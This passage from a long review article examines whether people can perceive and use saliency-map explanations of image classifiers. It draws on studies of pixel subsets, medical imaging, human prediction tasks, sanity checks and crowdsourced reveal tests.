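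The selected pixels were specific to one network's way of classifying, not just too subtle for people to see. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but a second ResNet18 trained on the same photographs classified those pixels with only 25.8 per cent accuracy.

### Are the patterns real?

Networks are often overconfident on strange images, so their high confidence on the masked photographs could be an accident. Carter and colleagues trained the new networks to check this. The new networks classified the selected pixels of photographs outside their training set about as accurately as ordinary networks classify whole photographs. The researchers concluded that the pixels carry real statistical patterns in the dataset, which any network trained for accuracy may learn to use.

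However, the choice of pixels depends on the original network's answer, so the mask can reveal that answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) demonstrates this problem for retraining checks in general. If a method masks the left or right side of an image depending on where the object is, a retrained classifier may learn the class from the mask's position alone.

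The CIFAR-10 results suggest that this happened to some extent. A ResNet20 trained on pixels selected by a ResNet18 reached 94.9 per cent accuracy, higher than the 92.5 per cent it achieves on whole photographs. A ResNet18 trained on pixels selected by a ResNet20 reached 92.5 per cent, lower than its 95.2 per cent on whole photographs. In both cases, accuracy was close to that of the network that chose the pixels, as it would be if the selection passed on that network's answers. Carter and colleagues instead take the success of these swaps as evidence that the patterns aren't specific to one network design.

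*Hide&Seek* (2026) describes a way to prevent such leaks. The method fills each gap by sampling plausible values for the hidden pixels, given the visible ones. Ideally, the completed images follow the same distribution as real ones, so a network can't tell which pixels are original. Filling the gaps with a constant value leaves the shape of the mask visible.

A few scattered pixels carry real information about the class, even if the figures for selected pixels overstate how much. A random choice of pixels can't reveal the class, yet networks trained on random pixels still got about half of the photographs right, five times the rate of guessing. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network trained on a random 10 per cent of pixels reached 64.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 for selected pixels and 77.2 for whole photographs.

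A subset of pixels can be enough for a network's decision without fully explaining it, and the network may rely on other pixels when it has the whole photograph. In ImageNet photographs, the subsets often lay outside the object: on the plate and the table for "pizza", on bamboo for "giant panda" and in the sky for "traffic light". Pixels were also concentrated along image borders, and Carter and colleagues interpreted both patterns as heavy reliance on backgrounds. But the faster search also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, where the exhaustive search did not. The exhaustive search had favoured the bottom border for ResNet20, but this mostly disappeared when the researchers broke ties at random. The location of the pixels therefore depends partly on the search.

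### Robust models and tidier maps

Some researchers expected adversarially trained networks to rely on more meaningful features, and the students in Bhusal and colleagues' study preferred saliency maps from such networks. But Carter and colleagues found that one adversarially robust network also classified CIFAR-10 images with at least 99 per cent confidence from apparently meaningless pixels. They give only example images for this network, without accuracy figures or tests with viewers. The examples show that robust networks can still overinterpret, but not how often they do.

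Averaging the predictions of several networks also made the subsets larger, as did randomly dropping a fifth of the pixels in training and in use. Dropping pixels raised accuracy on blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs by 5 to 6 points. The researchers count larger subsets as an improvement because the volunteers recognised more when they saw more pixels, but didn't show anyone the subsets from the improved models.

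Carter and colleagues warn against saliency methods that favour explanations people expect. If a model relies on meaningless pixels, a faithful method should return those pixels. A method biased towards familiar shapes may instead convince users that the model works as intended.

However, there are good reasons to smooth explanations. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) points out that optimising an image freely soon produces inputs unlike any real image, on which a network behaves unpredictably. The usual remedy is to blur or suppress fine detail, which removes artefacts but also removes detail that the model really uses. Researchers who select methods by their perceptibility scores will tend to reward smoothing whether it removes artefacts or detail the model uses.

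### X-rays and fine detail

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, a task that radiologists widely believe to be almost impossible. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For chest X-rays, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even on collections from other sources.

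Saliency maps didn't explain how the networks did this, because no region consistently informed the predictions. Covering the highlighted regions lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above. In most cases, the networks performed almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. If the evidence is spread across the image like this, a faithful map has no clear peak, so a viewer who looks for one will learn little.

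The signal also survived when the researchers filtered out the broad shapes in the X-rays and left only fine detail. The radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays, yet networks trained on them still performed well. A reveal test on such pictures would fail with any saliency method. The researchers ran no formal test with viewers, but it is hard to imagine one that people would pass.

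The result may not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could not predict race as accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, and that their predictions seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups. If so, the networks could be relying on ordinary medical features that experts can already name.

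Experts may also see a detail without using it. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2022) compared how blurring mammograms affected radiologists and networks. For soft-tissue lesions, removing fine detail affected the networks but not the radiologists. Earlier work had shown that radiologists notice blur of this size, so the detail was visible to them.

Changing how an image is displayed may help people use a signal they had neglected. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms* (2023), radiologists gave their overall impression of mammograms taken years before any cancer was visible. Removing the coarsest variations in brightness significantly improved their ability to sense which mammograms were abnormal. Only two of the four filters improved these judgements while preserving overall performance, so the benefit depends on which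 filter is used. People may therefore struggle to recognise a highlighted region because of how software displays it or what they have learned to look for, as well as because of the limits of human vision.

### Where the model looks and what it uses there

Viewers can often see and name everything that a saliency map highlights in a retinal photograph and still not know what the model used. Networks can predict a patient's sex from such photographs, with an AUC of 0.97 in the best-known study. Its maps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78 per cent of samples and the blood vessels in 71 per cent. An ophthalmologist can easily recognise both, but the maps don't show whether the model relied on the vessels' number, thickness, colour or arrangement.

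Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, call the information in a saliency map superficial because it shows where the evidence is without precisely describing the features there. They cite a 2021 article by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam that describes current explainable AI in health care as a "false hope". According to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), the features that allow sex to be predicted from fundus images are still hard to identify, even with heatmaps.

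A saliency map that highlights a sensible location isn't evidence that the model's decision was sound. *Learning from small data* (2023) examined networks that had misjudged a patient's sex. Maps computed for the correct sex often still highlighted relevant anatomy, such as the vessels. An ophthalmologist shown only such a map could find it convincing.

### Teaching people to see the feature

Delavari and colleagues tried to identify which visual properties a network used, as well as where they were in the image. They trained a VGG16 network on 3,306 retinal photographs to classify sex. Its saliency maps highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. They then used feature visualisation to alter a photograph so that the network's "male" or "female" output was as strong as possible. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and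 a more prominent optic disc, while the disc faded in the "female" versions.

The researchers derived 14 measurable hypotheses from these pictures and tested them on 100 new photographs. Nine held up, and five of those held up again on another 400 photographs. These five were that male eyes had a greater total vessel length, more branches, more nodes in the vessel network, more vessel coverage in the upper outer quarter of the retina and a darker area around the optic disc.

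These differences are small, at 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. For example, male eyes averaged 349 nodes and female eyes 333, with a standard deviation of more than 50. The altered pictures also suggested that the disc is larger, brighter and sharper in male eyes, but the measurements didn't confirm any of this. An ophthalmologist who relied on the pictures alone would have learned some false signs along with the real ones.

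The researchers next taught the confirmed features to people. Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs looked at 100 pairs of photographs, each showing one male and one female eye, and picked the male eye in each pair. They then trained for about 15 minutes, first with descriptions and illustrations of the features and then on 50 practice pairs with feedback, and took the test again.

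| Group | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Before training, neither group did significantly better than chance, even though the ophthalmologists had spent years looking at retinas. After training, both groups did about as well as the network they had learned from. The network's AUC was 0.66 on one set of test photographs and 0.73 on another. AUC can be read as the accuracy in picking the male eye from a random pair of one male and one female eye.

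The study shows that people can learn a visual distinction with the help of a model, even one that experts had overlooked. It doesn't establish how much the named features contributed, because everyone also practised with feedback and no group had practice alone. The researchers also didn't test whether the network relied on the five confirmed features. The best networks reach an AUC of 0.97 on this task, so much of what they use probably remains unnamed.

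The ophthalmologists' first result suggests that viewers may fail to recognise a highlighted feature because they never learned it. A perceptibility test of untrained viewers would then wrongly class the feature as imperceptible.

### Can an explanation name the property?

Critics of saliency maps don't necessarily reject all explanations, and other kinds may supply the missing property. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the criticisms and defends the use of explanations in medicine. The review *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* (2026) contrasts heatmaps with two alternatives. Some models take measurements such as vessel density as their input, so each importance score belongs to a named property. Concept-based models predict clinical concepts as an intermediate step towards the diagnosis.

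Contrastive explanations show what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Delavari and colleagues' study does this with "male" and "female" versions of the same eye. These versions are better evidence for the reply than the review's classification is, because they led to specific hypotheses that the researchers could not have drawn from the saliency maps alone. But the researchers still had to put the difference into words, and most of their 14 attempts did not hold up in both rounds of measurement.

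A concept-based explanation also needs a suitable concept. Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious candidates for explaining how networks predict race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density 0.54 and diagnoses at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65, while networks that used the images exceeded 0.95. Clipping the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density left the AUC at about 0.95. An explanation limited to these concepts would have used terms familiar to clinicians but described only a small part of the signal.

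People can sometimes recognise a property that they can't name. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) discusses a test in which participants see images that strongly activate one unit of a network and images that barely activate it, then pick which of two new images belongs with the first set. In one example, participants can solve the task because the images that barely activate the unit make it obvious that the unit doesn't detect corn, but it is much harder to put into words what the unit does detect.

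Asking an AI model to explain what a saliency map highlights introduces another risk. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that models asked about an image they had not been given described one that fitted their answer. These descriptions were not noticeably different from descriptions of real images, and models gave them even when the answer was correct. The paper didn't test descriptions of saliency maps, but a model that explained a highlighted area of a retina this way could name a plausible property of the vessels that the classifier never used.

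## Do people who see the highlights understand the model better?

Researchers usually test understanding by asking people to predict what a model will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of the task. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict what the model will do when the input changes.

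An explanation can reveal the model's output to the person being asked to predict it. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, describe a map that highlights the top half of a photograph whenever the model detects a bird and the bottom half whenever it doesn't. A viewer could predict every output from this map without knowing anything about how the model detects birds. Some studies therefore show maps only for practice examples and test people on new images without maps.

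### Will the network spot the horse?

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG16 network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones with the network's outputs. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these examples, missed it in three and falsely detected it in three.

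Half of the participants saw a saliency map beside each example. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer. Half of each group, with and without maps, saw a bar chart of the network's scores for its ten most likely labels. Nobody saw a map for the new photographs.

Participants with maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent without maps (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one correct answer out of 14. The bar charts had no significant effect, and confidence was about the same in all groups.

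Even the better result is poor. The researchers had picked many photographs that the network got wrong. It missed the animal in four of the 14 and reported one that wasn't there in another four. Because it reported the animal in ten photographs, someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71 per cent. Participants overestimated the network, expecting it to be right about two thirds of the time when it was right in only six of the 14 cases.

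Participants who saw the maps correctly predicted 49.2 per cent of the false alarms and 43.8 per cent of the misses. The averages for all participants were 46.9 and 36.7 per cent, so the maps seem to have helped mainly with misses. This is surprising, because the maps for missed animals highlighted very little. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design can't support firm conclusions about each type of error.

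The maps had a much larger effect on what participants said about the network. For each photograph, participants listed two or three features they thought the network used. The researchers divided these into features that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle, and general attributes, such as background, colour or lighting. Features that a map could highlight made up 83.9 per cent of the answers from participants who saw the maps and 54.6 per cent from those who did not. For horses, participants who saw the maps mentioned legs, tails, bellies and outlines more often, and colour and background less often.

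Participants evidently noticed the highlights and believed they mattered, but found this knowledge hard to apply to other images. A map may show that a horse's legs mattered in one photograph. To predict the model's answer for another photograph, where grass hides the legs, the viewer needs to know how much the score for "horse" would fall and whether a visible mane would make up for it. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest supplementing maps with a measure of how strongly each feature affects the model across many images, as TCAV does for concepts.

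### Properties that belong to the whole image

Participants with maps may also have been wrong to pay less attention to colour and lighting, since these can affect a network's answer. A saliency map can't show this directly because it scores individual pixels, while brightness and contrast are properties of the whole image.

Suppose a model's score for "horse" is the average brightness of the image. Brightening any pixel by a given amount raises the score by the same amount, so a gradient map gives every pixel the same saliency. The viewer sees an even tint and can't tell from it that the score depends on brightness.

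The map can be more misleading if the model responds to contrast. Suppose the score is the variance of the brightness,

V = (1/n) × Σ (x(i) − m)²,

where x(i) is the brightness of pixel i, m is the average brightness and n is the number of pixels. The gradient for pixel i is 2(x(i) − m)/n, so the map highlights pixels that are much lighter or darker than average. In a photograph of a small dark horse on pale sand, these pixels are the horse. A viewer would probably conclude that the model recognises horses, although a dark rock would get the same score. The map is a correct gradient and the viewer has read it correctly, but the conclusion is false. Maps of retinas failed to show which property of a blood vessel mattered, whereas here the property has no location at all.

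### Can people tell when the model is wrong?

*HIVE* (Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. It comprised 19 studies with 50 online workers each, 950 people in total. Two of the four methods compared, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image. The other two methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, match regions of the image to prototypes, which are patches of training photographs that the network treats as typical of a class.

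The researchers hid the predicted and true labels from the workers, who might otherwise have judged the label from their own knowledge and ignored the explanation. For the same reason, the researchers used photographs of 200 bird species, which non-experts find hard to tell apart. They also ran some studies on ImageNet.

In the agreement task, workers saw one explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the one for the true species, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. With the two heatmap methods, they also picked the species they thought the model had predicted.

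| Result for birds | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that workers believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that workers believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the true species when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the true species when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not reported | not reported |
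| Picked the model's prediction when it was right | 69.2% | 50.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Picked the model's prediction when it was wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | not reported | not reported |

When the model was wrong, workers with Grad-CAM identified its prediction about twice as often as the true species. They had learned something about what the model would answer, but not enough to correct the model. On ImageNet, they identified the true class only 51.2 per cent of the time even when the model was right.

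The BagNet result looks more like a failure of perception. BagNet always predicts the class with the most activated heatmap, so workers only had to pick the reddest of the four heatmaps. They did so about half the time when the model was right and 30 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Sunnie Kim and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps looked too similar.

Prototype explanations have a different weakness. Workers could see both the region of the bird and the matching prototype, but their ratings of how similar the two looked had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's similarity scores. They apparently couldn't see the similarity that the network had computed.

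### Trust in wrong predictions

With every method, workers believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Sunnie Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and argue that explanations encourage trust even when the model is wrong. But the study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that they raised trust. The researchers left that group out because the labels were hidden, and its members would have had no basis for judging the predictions. People may also assume that a model is usually right. Participants in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study overestimated the network too, though half of them saw no saliency maps.

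A better measure of the explanations is how much more often workers believed correct predictions than wrong ones. The gap was 5 percentage points for Grad-CAM and 3 for ProtoTree, but 18 for BagNet and 20 for ProtoPNet. Workers nevertheless rated their understanding of the methods between "fair" and "good", and lowered the rating slightly after learning how they had done. To switch to a model without explanations, they wanted it to be 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

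The pilot study in *Keeping Parts Honest* adapted both tasks and found that the explanations that were better for predicting a model's answer were worse for judging whether it was correct. In the four-way choice, its 33 participants picked the model's prediction 51.5 per cent of the time with the paper's part-based explanations and 38.4 per cent with Grad-CAM. When they judged whether a single prediction was correct, their accuracy, averaged over correct and wrong predictions, was 53.4 per cent with the part-based explanations and 64.6 per cent with Grad-CAM.

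Participants in this pilot rejected 57.1 per cent of wrong predictions explained by Grad-CAM, compared with 32.8 per cent among the workers in HIVE. They rejected 24.0 per cent of those explained by PDiscoFormer, which divides the bird into parts and adds a heatmap. The sample is small, and each method explained a different network, so some of the differences may come from the kinds of mistakes the networks made. Grad-CAM's different results in the two studies suggest that a saliency method's effect on trust can vary.

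### Users with machine-learning experience

Im, Andreas and Zhou recruited 43 people with machine-learning experience, who might get more out of saliency maps than other people, and gave them two tasks. Each task had 32 practice examples and 12 questions about individual images.

In the first task, participants chose which of two networks was more likely to classify a photograph correctly. Both networks were supposed to detect buses and trains, but the researchers had trained one on mislabelled photographs, so it detected cars, vans and trucks instead. In the second task, participants saw a network's answer for a photograph and predicted whether the answer would change after the researchers blurred a region covering about a third of the photograph.

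One group saw no maps. The other six saw SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or "oracle" maps, either with the practice examples only or with the questions as well. The researchers drew the oracle maps using simple rules designed to point to the right answer. For example, when a network had detected a bus or train, its oracle map highlighted a vehicle if the image contained one and some other object if it didn't.

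| Maps | Shown with | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Examples | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle | Examples | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | Examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

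No group differed significantly from the group without maps after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The groups had only about six people each, and most averages had a margin of error of around ten points, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect. SmoothGrad had both the best and the worst result for choosing a network, which suggests that chance strongly affected the results.

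In the first task, the difference between the two networks' oracle maps always indicated the right answer, but participants who saw these maps with the questions were right only three quarters of the time. They could see what the maps highlighted but disagreed about what it meant. One participant thought a network was detecting "long horizontal smears".

Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe the networks. The descriptions improved in only one of the tasks and only with oracle maps, though they conclude more broadly that explanations improved them. In that task, 41.7 per cent of participants with oracle maps mentioned that one network mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with 16.7 per cent of those without maps and 12.5 per cent of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

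In the blur task, maps seem to have made the descriptions worse. If the network had found no bus or train in the original photograph, blurring didn't change its answer. Five of the six people without maps noticed this pattern, compared with a third of those with oracle maps and an eighth of those with real ones. Participants who had maps for every image tended to describe how they read each map and rarely mentioned comparing an image with similar examples. Im and colleagues suggest that focusing on individual maps may have led these participants to miss simpler patterns.

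### A correct map of a simple rule

Participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* had to learn a rule from heatmaps that were easy to see and, for some participants, entirely correct. They looked at line graphs that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each graph contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) among random bumps of similar size. A heatmap marked where this feature was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. Someone who understood the rule only had to check whether the line rose or dipped in the coloured stretch.

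Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right half the time. The 51 participants with fully correct maps averaged 69.0 per cent, but few scored near that average. Twenty-three scored at least 80 per cent, and many others stayed close to chance. The random bumps occasionally masked the feature, so even someone who applied the rule perfectly might have made mistakes.

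For the other groups, the researchers shifted the coloured stretch partly off the feature. Average accuracy fell to 62.5 per cent when 85 per cent of the stretch was still correct, to 54.4 per cent at 70 per cent correct, and to 52.5 per cent at 55 per cent correct. The maps looked equally clear in every group, so a test of whether people could see the highlighted area would not have distinguished between the groups.

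Some people could also predict the AI's answers without being able to explain them. Of the 23 people who did well with correct maps, 12 could describe the rule, nine described something else, such as a trend in the line, and two reported no pattern. Across all groups, another 23 people described only the colouring, for example by saying that the AI focused on the "hot areas".

Participants' own sense of understanding was a poor indicator of how well they understood the model. In the two groups with the least correct maps, where accuracy was close to chance, about 40 per cent still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct maps, 59 per cent agreed.

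### Recognising a concept is an earlier step

*ConEx* tested whether people can recognise, match and describe what a map highlights. It compared its own method with two earlier ones that also find concepts automatically, ACE and MCD. Participants wrote short descriptions of what each concept showed, and the researchers measured agreement by converting these into word vectors and computing the similarity between them. Ideally, descriptions of the same concept are similar and those of different concepts are not.

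| Method | Matched to the right candidate | Judged recognisable | Similarity, same concept | Similarity, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

ConEx did best on every measure. Participants judged more of MCD's concepts recognisable than ACE's, though this difference could be due to chance, but they matched MCD's concepts significantly less often. A concept that people recognise may therefore still be hard to distinguish from others of the same class.

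The 58 participants didn't have to predict what the classifier would do. A participant could match a highlighted yellow beak to other yellow beaks and give it the same name as everyone else without knowing whether the classifier would still recognise the bird if the beak were hidden. The study also didn't include ordinary saliency maps, so it can't show whether dividing a map into concepts improves understanding.

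### Clinicians: trust, diagnosis and understanding

Studies with clinicians more often measure trust or diagnostic accuracy than understanding of the model. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Of the 34 studies that measured clinical decisions, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change in accuracy.

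Better diagnoses don't necessarily come from understanding the model. In one study in the review, clinicians' accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent with AI assistance that included SmoothGrad maps, but the improvement may have come from the AI's suggestions rather than the maps. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with Grad-CAM. They always read the 912 scans without heatmaps first, so part of the gain could have come from seeing the scans a second time.

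In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons an image from pituitary surgery with an AI's outlines of the anatomy and five kinds of additional information. The saliency map had the lowest average satisfaction score, 3.62 out of 5, although it wasn't significantly below two of the alternatives. A map of how certain the AI was had the highest, 4.18. The saliency map also scored lowest for showing how accurate the AI was and for helping surgeons understand how it worked. All of the displays were mock-ups, so the ratings reflect how surgeons felt about the idea, not what they could learn from a real map.

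*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* suggests that saliency maps can help clinicians who already know what to look for. One photograph in the study showed a person with Noonan syndrome, a genetic condition. Clinicians who saw explanations improved their diagnosis more on it than those who saw only the AI's prediction. An expert pointed out that the saliency map emphasised the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. But the researchers had picked this image because the groups differed so much on it. Participants also didn't seem to distinguish the saliency maps from another explanation, which scored whole regions of the face. They used the two names interchangeably.

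A clinician who reads a map perfectly may still be unable to tell when the model is wrong. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) found that maps didn't identify individual errors when a classifier moved between hospitals. For one type of network, the relation between how plausible a map looked and whether the answer was correct reversed between the two hospitals. A clinician who had learned to trust that network's plausible maps at the first hospital would be misled at the second.

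The paper also gives a mathematical reason for caution. In some networks, the score for a class is the average of the values in its class activation map, plus a constant. Because the score is computed from these values, the map can show where the score comes from, but it can't provide independent evidence that the answer is right.

### Is perceptibility necessary, sufficient or neither?

People can see the highlights in a saliency map clearly and still not understand the model. The oracle maps and the coloured line graphs were easy to see and contained the information people needed, but many participants didn't work out how to use it. They had to infer a rule from the highlights alone.

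Seeing the highlights isn't necessary for understanding the model either, because people can learn about a model from its answers alone. In Im and colleagues' blur task, the participants without maps did this best.

However, people can learn from a particular map only if they can read the part that carries the information. Choosing the reddest heatmap would have given BagNet's users the model's answer every time, but they couldn't reliably see which one was reddest. A more readable display might have helped them, but it would not have helped the people who stayed at chance with a clear and correct heatmap.

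Most of these studies changed the saliency method or the model, which also changed the content of the map, so they can't isolate the effect of readability. The comparison of heatmaps with GPT-3.5's written descriptions came closer to isolating it, because both used the same saliency scores. In that comparison, the explanations that people found easiest to understand didn't consistently help them guess the model's answers.

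Perceptibility may be enough when the user only needs to find something. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, doctors found the heat map useful for locating single abnormalities. They can do this by seeing where the colour is and checking the X-ray themselves, without knowing how the model works.

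## Do perceptibility scores agree with faithfulness scores?

A computer can run a deletion test on thousands of saliency maps in less time than it takes to recruit a few dozen viewers. If the maps that people read best also had the best faithfulness scores, researchers could skip the viewers. Several groups have therefore scored the same maps with both viewers and automatic tests. Some of the automatic scores measure faithfulness, as deletion and insertion do, and others measure localisation.

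### The same faces, shown to people and to a classifier

Biessmann and Refiano (2021) ran a reveal test on faces in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*. Sixty-two online workers looked at ten photographs and said whether each person was happy or angry, or answered "I don't know". Each face appeared in ten steps, from 5 to 60 per cent of its pixels, in order of saliency. Every worker saw every face with plain gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation. The researchers then gave the same partly masked faces to the classifier and measured how far its answers were from the right ones.

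People did best with guided backpropagation and worst with plain gradients. The gap was widest with about 15 per cent of the pixels visible, and everyone answered correctly at 60 per cent. The classifier's results didn't rank the methods consistently, since the three didn't differ significantly at most steps and plain gradients came out best at some. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that scores computed without people don't represent what makes an explanation useful to people.

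The classifier itself may have made the order unstable. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), a longer account of the experiment, reports results that work out to 59 per cent accuracy for the classifier on 114 whole faces. Sixty-nine of those faces were happy, so answering "happy" every time would have been right 61 per cent of the time. A classifier that can barely do the task gives little basis for ranking maps. The researchers also compared its answers with the true expressions, so a map that faithfully marked the evidence for a wrong answer would tend to preserve that answer and score badly.

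The longer account adds that when the classifier was wrong, workers gave the same wrong answer more often with guided backpropagation. Biessmann and Refiano take this as a sign that intuitive explanations lead people to follow a model's mistakes. But workers had only two expressions to choose from, so any wrong answer in these cases matched the classifier's. Workers also answered more often with guided backpropagation, almost twice as often as with plain gradients when little of the face was visible, and this alone could produce more matches.

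### Clear maps from scrambled networks

Guided backpropagation did well with people, but another kind of test suggests that its maps depend very little on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the model-randomisation check, which works as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map from a trained network.
2. Replace the parameters of the network's top layer, the one nearest the output, with random values and compute the map again.
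3. Do the same with the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

A random network has learned nothing from its training data, so a map that reflects what the trained network learned should change as more of the network is randomized. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change. Guided backpropagation's maps showed no change on any network or dataset, however much of the network was random. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes a companion check that compares maps from a network trained on correctly labeled images with maps from one trained on images with shuffled labels. If the maps look the same, the method isn't sensitive to what the network learned from the labels.

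These findings may explain the result with faces. Guided backpropagation tends to draw edges, and people need the edges of the mouth and eyebrows to tell a smile from a scowl. If the method behaves as it did in Adebayo and colleagues' tests, workers would have seen much the same lines with a random network. Biessmann and Refiano didn't run this check. Still, workers read expressions correctly from maps of a classifier that could hardly tell the expressions apart, so we can learn little about the classifier from their success.

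Other researchers have disputed the checks on several grounds. Adebayo and colleagues reported that Guided Grad-CAM also failed the checks, but a reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, suspected an error. The submission's Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical to those from guided backpropagation. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so it should be blank wherever Grad-CAM is zero. The reviewer also questioned a comparison between saliency maps and the output of a simple edge detector, because they only partly resembled each other and the differences might reflect the model.

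Some methods also copy the image into the map. One common method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, so a background with the value zero stays at zero whatever the gradient is. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) gives the example of a handwritten 3, whose shape remains visible in the map even when the network has learned from randomised data. The paper's modified method removes the shape. With layer-wise relevance propagation, a bird was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. A viewer who recognises the bird in such a map is recognising the photograph, but a reveal test would count this as a success.

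The outcome also depends on how the check is done. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results varied with the technique for randomising the parameters, although every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to the randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the original comparison confuses the effect of the model with the effect of the task. If every photograph shows one object on a plain background, two very different networks may both respond to the object's outline, so their maps will look alike. On tasks designed to avoid this confusion, guided backpropagation and plain gradients did equally well. The paper also notes growing evidence that networks with random parameters can be surprisingly capable, so they may be a poor stand-in for a model with no ability.

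Given these objections, one failed check is not enough reason to dismiss guided backpropagation. But the objections don't show that its maps reveal what a network has learned. Passing the check is weak evidence for any method, because a map can change when the parameters change and still be wrong both before and after.

### Keeping pixels and removing them

Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, ran a much larger reveal test, with about 3,200 online workers. They tested four saliency methods and a random ranking of the pixels on 300 photographs of food and 950 of animals. A worker first saw 5 per cent of a photograph and picked a label from a list or answered "I don't know". More pixels then appeared until the worker answered correctly. Ten workers judged each combination of photograph and method. The score is the area under the curve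 of accuracy against the share of the image visible.

They compared the workers' results with four automatic tests of faithfulness. The keep test gives a ResNet50 classifier only the highest-ranked pixels. The remove test hides those pixels first, like the deletion test, but tracks accuracy instead of the score for one label. The other two tests keep or remove pixels in the training images, retrain the network and then test it on whole photographs. In the table, higher scores are better except in the remove test.

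| Method | People, food | Keep, food | Remove, food | People, animals | Keep, animals | Remove, animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.669 | 0.159 | 0.752 | 0.619 | 0.115 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.340 | 0.060 | 0.696 | 0.311 | 0.048 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.265 | 0.072 | 0.592 | 0.294 | 0.054 |
| Plain gradients | 0.396 | 0.316 | 0.087 | 0.608 | 0.354 | 0.059 |
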